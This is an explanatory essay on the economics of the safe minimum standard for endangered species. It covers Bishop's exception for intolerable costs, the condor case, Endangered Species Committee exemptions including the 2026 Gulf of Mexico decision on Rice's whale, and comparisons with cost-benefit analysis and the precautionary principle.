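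Nescience by itself doesn't favour preservation either, since surprises can occur on both sides, and an unbuilt dam might have brought benefits that nobody foresaw. Irreversibility does favour preservation, because extinction is permanent, while the dam, like the oil beneath the condor's nests, can usually be left for later. This argument doesn't need minimax or a complete list of outcomes. But it supports waiting only while waiting costs fairly little, so it depends again on Ciriacy-Wantrup's original assumption about costs.

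Rolfe (1994) raised another objection to defending the standard on grounds of ignorance. If people know too little, they should try to learn more and then act on what they learn. Under a fixed rule, new information would be worthless because it could not affect the decision. For example, if botanists studied a rare plant for ten years and found that a common relative makes all the same chemicals, a government with a fixed rule would still protect the rare plant at the same expense.

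The objection is sound against an unbreakable rule, but Bishop and Scott propose what they call a soft constraint, which society can relax. The botanists' discovery would make people willing to sacrifice less for the plant, so they might no longer accept a cost that had seemed tolerable.

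## The exception for intolerable cost

Under the cost exception, society does not have to meet the safe minimum standard if doing so would have "unacceptably large" social costs. Bishop chose not to define this phrase, although the hardest cases depend on it.

### The insurance model

The clause is modeled on a homeowner's choice about fire insurance. Suppose a house is worth $200,000 and one such house in a thousand burns down each year, so the expected loss is $200 a year. Many owners would pay $500 a year for full cover, because the extra $300 protects them from ruin. Few would pay $20,000 a year, even though a fire would cost them ten times as much.

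An owner can make this decision without knowing the chance of a fire, by comparing the premium with the household's income. This method suited decisions about endangered species, where the cost of protection is often the only figure anyone can estimate.

The comparison with insurance is imperfect because an insured family is compensated after a fire, but nobody can compensate the world for an extinct species. Protection can also fail. Bishop warned in 1977 that the condor might already have fallen through its critical zone, in which case spending money on it would not save it. And a householder pays for his own security, whereas most of the people who would gain from a species' survival have not been born. Bishop therefore treated the decision as one about fairness between generations. The present generation has to decide how much to give up to spare later ones an uncertain but possibly large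 loss.

This is why he left the decision to society. No calculation can show how much living people owe to their descendants.

Bishop compared his clause with the advice of John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher, two economists who worked within cost-benefit analysis. They also gave preservation the benefit of the doubt, allowing development only if its measured advantage was so large that the unmeasured benefits of preservation probably could not outweigh it.

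Suppose a mine would earn $5 million a year more than the measured benefits of leaving a mountain alone. Krutilla and Fisher would ask whether the unmeasured benefits might be worth that much, while Bishop would ask whether it is too much for this generation to give up. The answers can differ because Bishop's depends on how rich the country is. A rich country could afford to give up $5 million a year even if the unmeasured benefits were probably worth less, while a poor country might be unable to, even if they were worth more.

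### The price of the condor

When Bishop applied the clause to the California condor in 1977, about 50 birds were left. Their last major nesting area also looked promising for oil and gas, and drilling there would almost certainly have wiped them out. He estimated that leaving the area undeveloped would cost society $3 million a year. That was probably too high, because he assumed that oil would stay at about $10 a barrel. Protecting the area only delayed the income, and a rising price would have reduced the cost of waiting.

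If the owner sold a barrel of oil for $10 and invested the money at 7 percent, it would grow to about $20 in ten years. If the price of oil also doubled in that time, waiting to sell would cost the owner almost nothing, ignoring extraction costs.

The next step was to subtract the benefits of protection that economists can measure. Hikers and campers enjoy the same undisturbed country that the condor needs. The area also had two small watersheds almost free of the pollutants found elsewhere in Southern California, which made them useful to scientists studying pollution. For illustration, Bishop supposed that such benefits might bring the net cost down to $1 million. He didn't estimate them properly because he thought even $3 million was clearly affordable.

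He noted that $3 million a year was perhaps 1 percent of what Americans spent on chewing gum. It came to about 1.4 cents a year for each American, but also to $60,000 for each living condor, which sounds like a lot to spend on one bird. The gum comparison shows that the country could afford to protect the condor, but not that this was the best use of the money, since the same sum might have saved several other species.

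The condor nearly died out anyway. In 1987 biologists caught the last wild bird, and all 27 surviving condors were then in captivity. Zoos bred them and began releasing their young in 1992, and there are now more than 500, most in the wild. National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, that American law has saved almost 300 species, including the condor, from extinction.

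The recovery programme costs a few million dollars a year, which is less than Bishop's $3 million adjusted for inflation, but most of the money goes on things he did not price, such as captive breeding and veterinary care. Lead turned out to be a major threat, because condors swallow bullet fragments in the carcasses they eat. California banned lead ammunition for all hunting in 2019, so hunters now bear part of the cost.

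Keeping oil companies away from the nests would not have been enough to save the bird. Anyone who accepts a first estimate of the cost of saving a species should expect further estimates, and may have to consider the cost exception more than once.

### The exception in American law

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 originally had no general cost exception for federal projects. That became a problem when the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, had almost finished the Tellico Dam and a biologist found a small endangered fish, the snail darter, in the river behind it. In 1978 the Supreme Court read the Act as a rule of strict precaution and stopped the dam, holding that Congress had intended to prevent extinctions "whatever the cost".

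Within months, Congress amended the law to create the Endangered Species Committee, a group of senior officials, soon nicknamed the "God Squad", who can exempt a project. Under the ordinary procedure, the committee may grant an exemption only if there is no reasonable alternative, the project is in the public interest and matters to a whole region or the nation, and its benefits clearly outweigh those of any course that would conserve the species. The committee must also require measures to limit the harm.

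This test is easier to meet than Bishop's, because a project's benefits can clearly outweigh the alternatives even when the country could easily do without the project. The test still favours the species, since the benefits must "clearly" outweigh the alternatives and a narrow advantage is not enough.

Brown (2026), in *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*, counts three meetings and two exemptions before 2026. The committee's main decisions are these:

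| Year | Project | Species at risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Tellico Dam, Tennessee | Snail darter | Refused |
| 1979 | Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming | Whooping crane | Exempted, with conditions |
| 1992 | 44 timber sales, Oregon | Northern spotted owl | Exempted 13 sales, but the government later withdrew the request |
| 2026 | All federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico | Rice's whale and others | Exempted |

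The committee unanimously refused the Tellico exemption on economic grounds. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser, pointed out that the dam's benefits would not cover even the remaining cost of finishing and running it. In work that Bishop describes, Krutilla and Fisher had advised analysts to check whether a development makes money before counting any environmental damage, because several developments did not.

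Congress exempted the dam anyway, in a spending bill later in 1979. The snail darter survived because biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers and found more elsewhere, and the government took it off the endangered list in 2022. Bishop wanted public institutions to decide what cost was too high, but in this case two of them disagreed, and Congress overrode the one that had examined the costs.

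### The Gulf exemption of 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the committee to meet at least every quarter, but it did not meet until 31 March 2026, its first meeting since 1992. The meeting lasted about 15 minutes, according to The Lens' *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico*. The United States was at war with Iran, which was trying to block the main oil route out of the Persian Gulf, and the average American petrol price had just passed $4 a gallon. The Gulf of Mexico supplies about 2 million barrels of oil a day, almost 15 percent of the country's output.

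The Gulf is also the only home of Rice's whale. About 50 remain, roughly as many as there were condors when Bishop wrote. The government's own analysis had found that oil and gas production was likely to jeopardize the species. The committee voted unanimously for the exemption.

The committee granted the exemption under a separate provision instead of the ordinary test. That provision requires an exemption whenever the defence secretary finds that national security makes one necessary, and Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026) note in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas* that this was its first use. According to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, the committee took the view that the usual standards and the duty to require protective measures do not apply in such cases. So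 nobody had to show that protecting the whale would cost too much.

There was little sign that it would. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth acknowledged that production was not facing a halt at the time. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the exemption, argues in *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* that the government had not refused any permits in the Gulf because of the Act. The protections in force included steps to keep ships from hitting the whales. Noe and colleagues, who advise the industry, say only that some operators found such measures onerous.

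Hegseth was concerned that environmental groups might persuade a court to strike down the government's approvals, which would stop production. He wanted to remove this threat "rather than waiting to see if it materializes". This is also an insurance argument, for protecting the oil supply, and it has some force in wartime. At $100 a barrel, a complete halt would take $200 million worth of oil off the market every day.

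But when a court struck down an earlier approval in August 2024, it delayed the effect of its ruling for several months so that the government could write a new one. A halt would also have been reversible, since the oil would still have been there. On the published evidence, the exemption would not pass Bishop's test. Hegseth described a large loss that might follow from a lawsuit, rather than the cost of keeping the whale alive.

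The exemption has also made it harder to find out what the whale needs. A Louisiana judge had ordered a new government study of the industry's effects on the species, but withdrew the order because of the exemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After ‘God Squad’ Action* (2026). The committee's order requires existing protective measures to continue, but the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program finds it unclear whether anyone can enforce them under the Act. A separate law protecting marine mammals still applies.

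Opponents filed at least three lawsuits against the exemption. In June 2026 a federal court dismissed an older case about the government's analysis of Gulf drilling because the exemption had left nothing for the court to decide. WORLD's *Court kills fourth lawsuit challenging Gulf oil drilling* (2026) reported the end of another case in November.

### Does the clause rule anything out?

One worry about the cost exception is that it makes the standard impossible to break. A government could let any species die out and say that the cost of saving it was intolerable.

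The clause excludes some decisions, because a modest profit is not a good enough reason for an extinction. Suppose a dam that would wipe out a species would bring in $12 million a year, and leaving the river alone would bring in $11 million. A cost-benefit analyst who found no other benefits would recommend the dam. To build it under the safe minimum standard, a government would have to argue that the country could not bear to give up $1 million a year, and nobody would believe that of a rich country.

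At the other extreme, the clause clearly allows a poor country to give up a species if saving it would mean hunger. Between these extremes it gives very little guidance, so two reasonable governments could decide the same case differently.

The clause still leaves the burden of proof on the developer. Some economists object that nobody could prove a project harmless. Seidl and Tisdell reply that this objection confuses the burden of proof, which determines who must produce the evidence, with the standard of proof, which determines how strong the evidence must be. A court can require a company to show that a loss is probable without demanding certainty.

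A government could make the clause more specific by fixing a limit in advance. Berrens and colleagues (1998), in *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach*, examined how this might work for endangered fishes in the Colorado and Virgin river basins in the United States. When the government designates critical habitat for a species, it may exclude an area if the benefits of excluding it outweigh the benefits of including it, unless the species would then go extinct. They treated this procedure as a working version of the safe minimum standard. Using models of the regional economies, they estimated that protecting the fish would reduce output by well under 1 percent.

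That is good evidence that protecting a species can be cheap even when it affects the water supply of a large, dry region. It is weaker evidence about what people will tolerate, because the percentage depends on which area's economy the analyst measures the loss against. A loss of $10 million is 0.001 percent of a $1 trillion regional economy, but if it all falls on one county with a $200 million economy, it is 5 percent of that county's economy.

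Other economists have tried to calculate a cost limit from expected welfare, or to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to decide whether the cost is acceptable. Seidl and Tisdell reject the second approach. They argue that species and landscapes belong to everyone, so deciding what to give up for them depends on people's values and institutions, and adding up money prices can't replace that decision. This seems a correct reading of Bishop, who himself put the question outside economics. But it means that the clause gets its meaning from actual decisions, as a phrase like "reasonable care" gradually does from judges' rulings. The American committee has made so few decisions that there are almost no cases to draw on.

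Governments can also avoid the clause by weakening the standard. In July 2026 the American government narrowed its definition of harming a protected species. Bittel (2026), writing for an environmental group in *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not*, says the new definition no longer covers habitat destruction. A developer who wants to fill in a pond may then not need to claim that saving its fish would cost too much.

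### Intolerable to whom?

Seidl and Tisdell repeat the economist Ulrich Hampicke's question about unacceptable costs: "For whom unacceptable?" Bishop spread the cost of protecting the condor over the whole United States. People who live beside a protected species often view the cost differently.

Suppose a new reserve takes grazing land from 200 families that each earn $2,000 a year, and each family loses half its income. This is a disaster for the families, but the total loss is $200,000 a year, or 2 cents per taxpayer in a country with 10 million taxpayers. If the government compensates the families, nobody bears an intolerable cost, and no reason remains to use the exception.

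Hampicke gave the same answer. He thought that in many conservation disputes in developing countries, a fairer distribution of wealth would make it unnecessary to ask whether the cost was unacceptable. He wrote that future generations are really asking the present one for a fairer distribution, though they seem to be asking for sacrifices.

The argument works well for costs that are small in total and fall on a few people. It also gives governments a useful test, since a minister who says that conservation would ruin local farmers should have to explain why the country can't compensate them. But if the country is poor, the money may have to come from richer countries, whose own conservation laws don't require them to send it. Redistribution also doesn't reduce the total cost, so if protecting a river would cost everybody a third of their income, the cost would be intolerable even if it were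 shared fairly.

What people regard as intolerable can also change. Seidl and Tisdell use a diagram of Hampicke's to show that a society may come to accept more conservation when prices, incomes or education change, without necessarily being worse off. A government that wants to keep the standard can therefore try to reduce resistance first, for example by retraining loggers before it closes a forest.

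Some scholars want the affected communities to discuss the standard and agree on it themselves. Seidl and Tisdell are sympathetic but doubt that local control always helps. People notice dirty air and water, but the disappearance of a plant may have no visible effect on their lives. Some of those who lose will also never be recognized as having a stake.

National committees have a different weakness. The six officials Brown lists as voting for the Gulf exemption all belonged to the administration that wanted it. They could consider the price of petrol that spring, but none had the job of representing people who might want the whale a century later.

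### Many small costs

Paul O'Connell, an economist commenting on Bishop's early work, raised another difficulty in 1972. A country has to deal with hundreds of species, so the total cost of saving them may be intolerable even if each one is cheap to save.

Bishop replied that the condor was unusually expensive to protect because its habitat lay over possible oil fields. Protecting most species requires only a modest population and a place for it to live, which should cost much less. He accepted that the question needed more research.

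A rough calculation supports him. The federal government then listed 188 American mammals, birds and reptiles as threatened. If each had cost as much as the condor, $3 million a year, the total would have been $564 million a year, or about $2.50 a person. According to Bittel, about 1,700 species have been listed since 1973. Bishop's $3 million is worth roughly $16 million today, so protecting all of these species at the condor's price would cost about $27 billion a year, or around 0.1 percent of the American economy.

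The United States could therefore afford to apply the standard very widely. Poorer countries with more species might not be able to, so the logic of the objection matters for them.

Suppose a country considers any single cost of up to $5 million a year tolerable, but could not bear more than $100 million a year in total. It has 30 endangered species, each of which would cost $4 million a year to protect. If officials judge each species' cost separately, they will approve all 30 and spend $120 million a year. If they keep a running total, they will stop after 25, and the last five species will die out only because biologists reported them late.

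It would be better to consider all the species together. If their costs differed, the country could save the most species by protecting the cheapest first, but this would treat a wild relative of wheat as no more important than an obscure beetle. To account for that difference, officials would have to judge which species matter most, a judgement the safe minimum standard was supposed to spare them. They can apply the standard without ranking species only while the country can afford to protect every species on the list.

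The costs of protecting different species can also overlap. In the Australian forest that Rogers and Sinden studied, a single decision not to log would protect 18 threatened and rare species, so counting the full cost once for each species would exaggerate the total eighteenfold. This is a reason to apply the standard to places instead of single species. Bishop suggested that economists study what it would cost to protect examples of every major type of ecosystem.

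The losses from using the exception add up in the same way. No single extinction destroys the ability to adapt that Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted to protect, so a committee that considers one project at a time could find each loss acceptable and still allow far too many. Earlier cases each concerned one project and one species, according to Earthjustice, but the Gulf exemption covered a whole industry in a single decision and could affect at least 20 endangered and threatened species.

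## The standard between strict precaution and cost-benefit analysis

Never using the cost exception would amount to strict precaution, and using it whenever a project was expected to bring a net gain would amount to cost-benefit analysis. Defenders of the safe minimum standard think there is a sensible position between the two, but their four different arguments for it lead to rather different rules.

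### What the defenders reject

They object to cost-benefit analysis mainly because analysts weigh an extinction like any other cost. Alan Randall and Michael Farmer (1995), quoted by Bishop and Scott, object that giving up "90 cents worth of biodiversity to gain a dollar's worth of ground beef" then counts as a net gain.

Analysts also usually judge one project at a time. Rolfe recounts an analogy from the biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich about a man who removes rivets from aeroplane wings and says this must be safe because no plane has crashed yet. No single rivet is worth much, so someone who values them one by one will let him carry on until a wing fails.

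Another complaint is about discounting, which means giving future gains and losses less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a dollar lost a century from now counts as 5 cents today. Bishop and Scott ask how it can be fair to value a medicine at a twentieth of its worth because the patient will be born later.

Defenders of the safe minimum standard reject strict precaution because somebody has to bear its costs. Crowards (1997), in *Nonuse Values and the Environment*, argues that refusing every development that harms nature would mean giving up a great deal and could hurt people who are already disadvantaged. Some people try to justify strict precaution by giving each species infinite value, but this leaves a wildlife agency with no reason to choose a rescue plan with a 90 percent chance of success over one with a 10 percent chance, because both have infinite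 expected value.

Randall (2020), in *On Intergenerational Commitment, Weak Sustainability, and Safety*, uses a model of a community that lives off one fragile resource to argue that safety can even be ruinous. Suppose, with invented figures, that each household in a fishing village can safely catch 3 tonnes a year. Catching 10 tonnes instead brings a 5 percent chance each year that the stock collapses. After a collapse there is nothing to catch, and the stock has a 20 percent chance of recovering each year. In the long run the fish are there 80 percent of the time, so heavy fishing brings in an average of 8 tonnes a year per household. If a household needs 4 tonnes a year to survive, the safe policy guarantees starvation. Heavy fishing gives the village a chance of surviving, provided it saves enough in good years to live through the bad ones.

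However, the fish in this model can recover, unlike an extinct species. The example shows that a safe policy can be unaffordable, which is why the standard has a cost exception, but it doesn't justify risking extinction when people could live comfortably without taking that risk.

### A rule that only a serious decision can relax

Randall and Farmer would let governments use cost-benefit analysis for most decisions, but not for those that threaten a species' survival. In those cases the safe minimum standard would apply until society had gone through a "serious and searching decision process". Randall had earlier compared this to Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Society would commit in advance not to pursue projects that it would later regret.

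Randall argued that people with very different ethical views could accept the arrangement. Rolfe summarizes three versions of the case:

- Utilitarians, who want the best total result for everyone, have reason to fear that short-sighted people will squander species and regret it. They can accept the standard as a safeguard against this.
- Contractarians ask what rules everybody would agree to from a fair starting point. If the parties did not know which generation they would belong to, they would probably want to protect the conditions for their own existence before bargaining over anything else.
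- People who think in terms of moral duties can hold that humans owe nature substantial sacrifices, but not unlimited ones.

In all three versions, cost-benefit analysis still has a place once species are safe, because satisfying people's preferences matters too.

This is a good argument for starting from the standard, but it doesn't settle when to depart from it. Rolfe points out that the three groups may understand an unbearable cost differently. Suppose saving a forest would keep a poor region poor for another twenty years. A utilitarian would add up the lost welfare, while somebody who believed in duties would ask whether the region's people had a stronger claim than the forest. They could support the same rule until a hard case like this arose, and then disagree about what to do.

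Rolfe also thinks the Ulysses story proves less than it seems to. Ulysses knew exactly what the Sirens would do to him, and being tied up was plainly worth the discomfort, so a cost-benefit analyst would have given him the same advice. People deciding about an obscure plant don't know what they would lose. Defenders of the standard often appeal to both weakness of will and ignorance, but these problems call for different rules. Weakness of will calls for a strict rule, because people will always find excuses to relax it, while ignorance calls for a rule flexible enough to let people act on what they learn.

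### A separate tier for grave decisions

Norton and Toman (1997), in *Sustainability*, suggested a "two-tiered" system for making decisions as a starting point for economists and ecologists who disagreed about how to value nature. As Bishop and Scott describe it, markets and ordinary policy would handle choices with modest or short-lived effects. Choices with large, lasting and irreversible effects would go to a public process that considered applying the safe minimum standard.

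Michael Toman had sketched the idea in 1992 in the magazine Resources, based on work with Bryan Norton and Pierre Crosson. He pictured a chart that plots every possible kind of environmental damage by its cost and how hard it is to reverse. Society draws a line across the chart, weighing costs and benefits on one side and ruling out the damage in advance on the other. Toman expected an ecologist who thought nature fragile to put almost all irreversible damage off limits, whatever its estimated cost. An economist who discounted the future heavily would look mainly at cost and might put almost nothing off limits. Toman offered no formula for where the line should go.

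One reason Crowards gives for having two processes is that people's preferences as consumers can conflict with their preferences as citizens. A woman might buy the cheapest beef and still vote for a law that stops ranchers from clearing the last rainforest. An analyst who looked only at her shopping would miss what she thinks the country should do.

Later accounts number the tiers in opposite orders and also disagree about how binding the standard is. In Seidl and Tisdell's version, the standard is part of a framework that everyday economic decisions may not override. In Bishop and Scott's version, the tier guarantees that the public process will consider the species, but they stress that the process could still decide against it.

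The system also depends on sorting decisions correctly. Draining one pond is a small decision, but if officials sort projects one at a time, thousands of small projects could together destroy an ecosystem without any of them reaching the tier for grave decisions.

### A price for protecting the future

Bishop and Scott's soft constraint is primarily a tool for analysts. Economists have no accepted way to weigh fairness to future generations against present income, but they can plan a region's economy twice, first without and then with the requirement that every species survive. If the region earns $1,000 million a year under the first plan and $988 million under the second, full protection costs $12 million a year. The public can then decide whether that cost is too high.

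Mainstream economists can accept this much without changing their methods. Bishop and Scott go further, and use the law of trusts to argue that society should lean towards paying. A trustee manages property for somebody else, such as a child. American courts expect trustees to take fewer risks than they might with their own money. In 1950 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a trustee's primary duty was to preserve the assets and keep the principal safe. If the present generation holds the earth in trust for future generations, it should put more weight on avoiding losses than on making gains.

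The comparison supports caution, but not necessarily the protection of each species. A trustee who owns a field may usually sell it and buy bonds, as long as the fund keeps its value. Many economists take the same view of nature. Toman describes them as treating natural resources, machines and knowledge as largely interchangeable sources of well-being, so that a generation that destroys a forest can make up for it by leaving better laboratories. The trust argument therefore works best for things that have no substitute, such as the systems that support life. In his later work, Randall similarly favours passing on undiminished total wealth and adequate stocks of a few critical natural resources.

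### A flag for closer study

Rolfe (1995), in *Ulysses Revisited*, gives the standard a much smaller role, arguing that it may serve simply as a signal to examine costs and benefits more carefully.

Careful studies are expensive, so it makes sense to save them for decisions where a mistake would be serious. Suppose a full study of a dam costs $500,000 and has a 10 percent chance of preventing a $20 million mistake. The study is worth $2 million on average, so the government should pay for it. The same study would be a waste of money for a car park. In Rolfe's version, officials treat the danger of extinction as a sign that their decision is probably more like the one about the dam.

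Rolfe reaches this modest conclusion because he doubts that the standard is independent of cost-benefit analysis. Both depend on what people want. If people came to care more about wildlife, analysts would find larger benefits from protecting it and voters would tolerate higher costs, so both methods would favor more protection. He also asks why a government that thinks people undervalue nature would correct the mistake in one method and leave it in the other.

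Crowards also regards the standard as a supplement to cost-benefit analysis, though for him it gives real priority to protection. Crowards (1998), in *Safe Minimum Standards*, warns that users of the standard can go badly wrong if they refuse to measure the benefits of nature. They may then treat everything a project would earn as the cost of stopping it. The following invented case, in millions of dollars a year, shows the problem:

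| | Earnings from the dam | Measured benefits of leaving the river alone | Net cost of refusing the dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dam | 500 | 480 | 20 |
| Small dam | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Refusing the large dam would cost society only $20 million, less than refusing the small one. But an official who looked only at earnings might call the loss of $500 million intolerable and approve the large dam. Ignoring the benefits of nature therefore favours the biggest projects, which may also be the most destructive. Bishop avoids this error by defining the cost of protection as what development would earn minus the measurable benefits of preservation.

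Seidl and Tisdell object that the flag defeats the standard's purpose, because Ciriacy-Wantrup did not think that a more careful estimate could deal with deep uncertainty. In a 1961 paper on water pollution, he suggested keeping enough oxygen in a river for fish to live, and counted it as an advantage that nobody would then have to put a price on clean water. Their objection is persuasive as history, but it doesn't show that Rolfe's use of the standard is bad. Even if a government does no more than study such projects properly, it will avoid some mistakes.

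### What economists can already count

Many economists see no need for a separate standard, because cost-benefit analysis can already include what the standard's defenders care about. Krutilla and Fisher developed the fullest version of this reply. As Bishop describes their method, if a development would be profitable, the analyst compares the profit with every measurable benefit of preservation. If the development still looks better, the analyst considers what the measurements leave out and, when in doubt, favors preservation. In a well-known study of Hells Canyon, where power companies wanted to build a dam, the measured benefits were large enough to favor preservation without this second step.

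One omission is quasi-option value, the extra value of delaying an irreversible step when better information may arrive later. Suppose a mine would be worth $10 million if it opened now and $9 million if it opened in five years. A plant growing at the site has a 20 percent chance of yielding a drug worth $40 million, and a five-year study would show whether it does. The plant's expected value is $8 million, so an analyst who compared opening the mine now only with permanent protection would open the mine.

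But the government can also wait for the study. It then has a 20 percent chance of keeping a plant worth $40 million and an 80 percent chance of opening the mine for $9 million, so the expected value of waiting is $15.2 million. If nobody learned anything in the meantime, waiting would be worth at most $9 million. The difference of $6.2 million is the quasi-option value, and it comes entirely from being able to act on the study's results.

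Existence value is another omission. Many people would pay something just to know that blue whales are still alive, even if they never expect to see one, but no market price reflects this.

Krutilla and Fisher had two further reasons to think that analysts underestimate the value of nature. First, people usually demand more money to give something up than they would pay to obtain it, so an analyst who asks hikers what they would pay to keep a valley gets a lower figure than one who asks what they would accept for losing it. Second, engineers can find new ways to generate the same electricity, but they can't manufacture a substitute for seeing a wild condor. As people get richer and technology improves, the condor should become more valuable relative to the power station.

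According to *Valuing the Environment for Decisionmaking* in Issues in Science and Technology, analysts can also allow for people's dislike of risk and require every option to meet minimum environmental standards before choosing the best one.

Bishop replied that quasi-option value is a useful idea for the next decade or two, but not a powerful one for the distant future. In the example of the mine, the analyst needed to know the chance of finding a drug, its value and the length of the study. Nobody has such figures for what a species might contribute in 200 years. Bishop thought these ideas were mainly useful for showing that protection costs less than it first appears to.

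This answer is right about the arithmetic. But the benefit of the doubt was meant for exactly the values that analysts cannot calculate, so Krutilla and Fisher can accept the answer and still see no need for another rule. They cannot, however, give a reason to protect a species whose benefits, fully measured, would fall slightly short of the costs. To justify protection in that case, a defender of the standard has to appeal to fairness.

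The safe minimum standard also has a measurement problem, because it relies heavily on the cost of protection. The legal scholar Sunstein notes that even this cost is hard to forecast, since environmental rules often lead companies to invent cheaper technology. An estimate that looks intolerable today may turn out to be too high.

### The value of one more species

Simpson and Craft challenged the assumption that extinction might cause large losses when they estimated in 1996 that one more species was worth about $33,000. Bishop and Scott report that the two economists also estimated how much drug research would lose if a quarter of all species disappeared: $111 billion in present value, or about 0.01 percent of projected world product. "Projected world product" must mean the present value of all future output, because $111 billion was roughly a third of 1 percent of world output in 1996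 alone.

An invented example shows why each species is worth so little when there are many. Suppose a drug would be worth $1 billion, and each plant species has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing it. One extra species matters only if it contains the drug and no other species does. If there are 9,999 others, the extra one is worth about $45. If there are only 999 others, it is worth about $368,000. The cost of losing a species is therefore almost nothing at first, but it rises as more are lost.

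Bishop and Scott compare this with the European settlers who saw the New World as an inexhaustible store of resources. The limits became clear only as people used more of it. They add that biotechnology could lower the value of species by making individual ones easier to replace, or raise it by providing many more uses for them.

Bishop and Scott also question how easily one drug can replace another. Simpson and Craft had pointed out that new drugs usually displace old ones, and that aspirin helps with some symptoms of AIDS. Bishop and Scott replied that they would not want to be the ones to comfort AIDS patients with this fact. In a 1999 paper, Craft and Simpson tried a second model that did not assume such close substitutes, and concluded that the value of a species depended on the model used.

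Bishop and Scott suggest judging whether a loss is large by how many people it affects and how badly. They reject a percentage of world product as the test. AIDS had only a modest effect on world output, yet governments rightly treated it as a disaster because it severely harmed the people who had it.

These are fair answers, and large losses remain possible, but the answers don't show that losing any particular species is likely to cause one. If saving an obscure beetle costs $4 million a year, its defenders will struggle to justify that expense by its expected use in medicine. They need to rely on other uses, the beetle's place in an ecosystem, or a moral reason to save it.

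Bishop and Scott explain that the safe minimum standard is a goal, like a national limit on sulphur emissions. A government can pursue it with taxes, subsidies or tradable permits if those are cheaper than bans. They are responding to economists who dislike the standard because they associate environmental "standards" with rules that force every factory to install the same equipment, often at needless expense.

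Others think fairness to the future needs no special attention, because growth will make later generations richer. Bishop and Scott reply that national income is a poor measure of welfare, since it includes spending on prisons and on cleaning up pollution, and that nobody knows how long growth will last. Krutilla and Fisher's point about technology also suggests that richer descendants may care even more about the few things money cannot buy, because they will have plenty of everything else.

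### Precaution and the burden of proof

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against possible harm before scientists have proved it. Weak versions allow early action, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Strong versions require early action, as in the World Charter for Nature, adopted by the United Nations General Assembly in 1982, which states that an activity should not proceed if people do not fully understand the harm it could cause.

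The weak version is hard to disagree with, but it leaves open how much to spend. The strong version comes close to strict precaution, and it can forbid every option. Suppose a hydroelectric dam might wipe out a fish species, and the coal plant that would be built instead might help push the climate past a point of no return. Nobody fully understands either danger, so a government that followed the strong version could build neither. If blackouts might also cause lasting harm, the rule would forbid going without the electricity too.

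The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), proposed a consistency test for such cases. A version of the principle strict enough to justify a precaution must not also rule that precaution out. If the mere possibility of grave harm would stop both the dam and the coal plant, the government should require stronger evidence or a more serious harm, until the principle favours one of them. Randall similarly suggests looking at the evidence for a threat, the size of the worst harm and how well the best available remedy would work. Closing land to development reliably saves a grass from bulldozers, for example, but it did not protect the condor from lead in the carcasses it ate when its nesting grounds were closed to drilling.

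The safe minimum standard resembles these moderate principles. It applies only when a resource nears its critical zone, and the cost exception keeps precautions proportionate. Seidl and Tisdell think the two approaches differ mainly in scope, since the precautionary principle covers many kinds of environmental harm, while Ciriacy-Wantrup's standard concerns renewable resources. Under both, people who face a possible irreversible loss should err towards keeping their options open.

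The burden of proof determines which losses occur when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that 6 of 40 proposed dams would each wipe out a different local fish species, but biologists cannot tell whether any of the dams would do so. If conservationists must prove harm, all 40 dams go ahead and 6 species die out. If developers must prove that their dams are harmless, none go ahead, and the country loses the 34 that would have done no harm. Putting the burden on developers makes sense if losing the 6 species is worse than losing the 34 harmless dams.

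Approaches to irreversible loss differ in what they require the developer to prove:

| Approach | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | The project's expected benefits exceed its costs |
| Krutilla and Fisher's method | The measured gain is larger than any likely unmeasured loss |
| Weak precautionary principle | Nothing in particular, but regulators may act before they have proof of harm |
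| Safe minimum standard | The project does not endanger the resource, or protecting the resource would cost intolerably much |
| Strong precautionary principle | The project is harmless |

Under the safe minimum standard, a country could still build a few of the 40 dams if doing without them would be intolerable. The developers would have to make that case, and showing that the dams would be profitable would not be enough.

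### Is the middle position stable?

Critics say the standard is inconsistent. *The Rationality of a Safe Minimum Standard* (Farmer and Randall, 1998) reports their argument that whatever justifies business as usual cannot also justify abandoning it when a species is in danger. On this view, if maximizing net benefits is the right goal for roads and hospitals, it should be the right goal for rivers too.

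Farmer and Randall reply that society's ranking of outcomes may be incomplete. People may know fairly well how to weigh a faster road against a higher tax but have no settled view on how to weigh a species against income. A government can then use the ranking where it exists and make a special decision where it doesn't. This reply is sound as long as the ranking really is incomplete, but it is weaker where economists can show what people would give up for a species.

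Another argument that the safe minimum standard reduces to cost-benefit analysis uses only arithmetic. Suppose a country saves every species that costs less than $5 million a year to save and gives up every species that costs more. It makes the same choices as a country that follows cost-benefit analysis and values each species at $5 million a year, so the limit on tolerable cost seems to act as a price on each species.

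The two countries would act alike for different reasons, and would act differently when circumstances changed. If the first country became poorer, it would lower its limit because it could afford less. If botanists found that a certain plant was probably useless, the second country would lower that plant's price at once. The first would have no reason to change its limit if it protected the plant out of duty.

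Whether the safe minimum standard remains distinct from cost-benefit analysis depends on the reason for adopting it. If the only reason is that analysts cannot yet measure the benefits of nature, every improvement in measurement brings the standard closer to cost-benefit analysis, as Rolfe expected. If the reason is that living people should not enrich themselves at the expense of people who cannot object, that reason still applies when measurement improves. In some models, maximizing expected welfare itself leads to a safe minimum standard, so the two approaches don't conflict.

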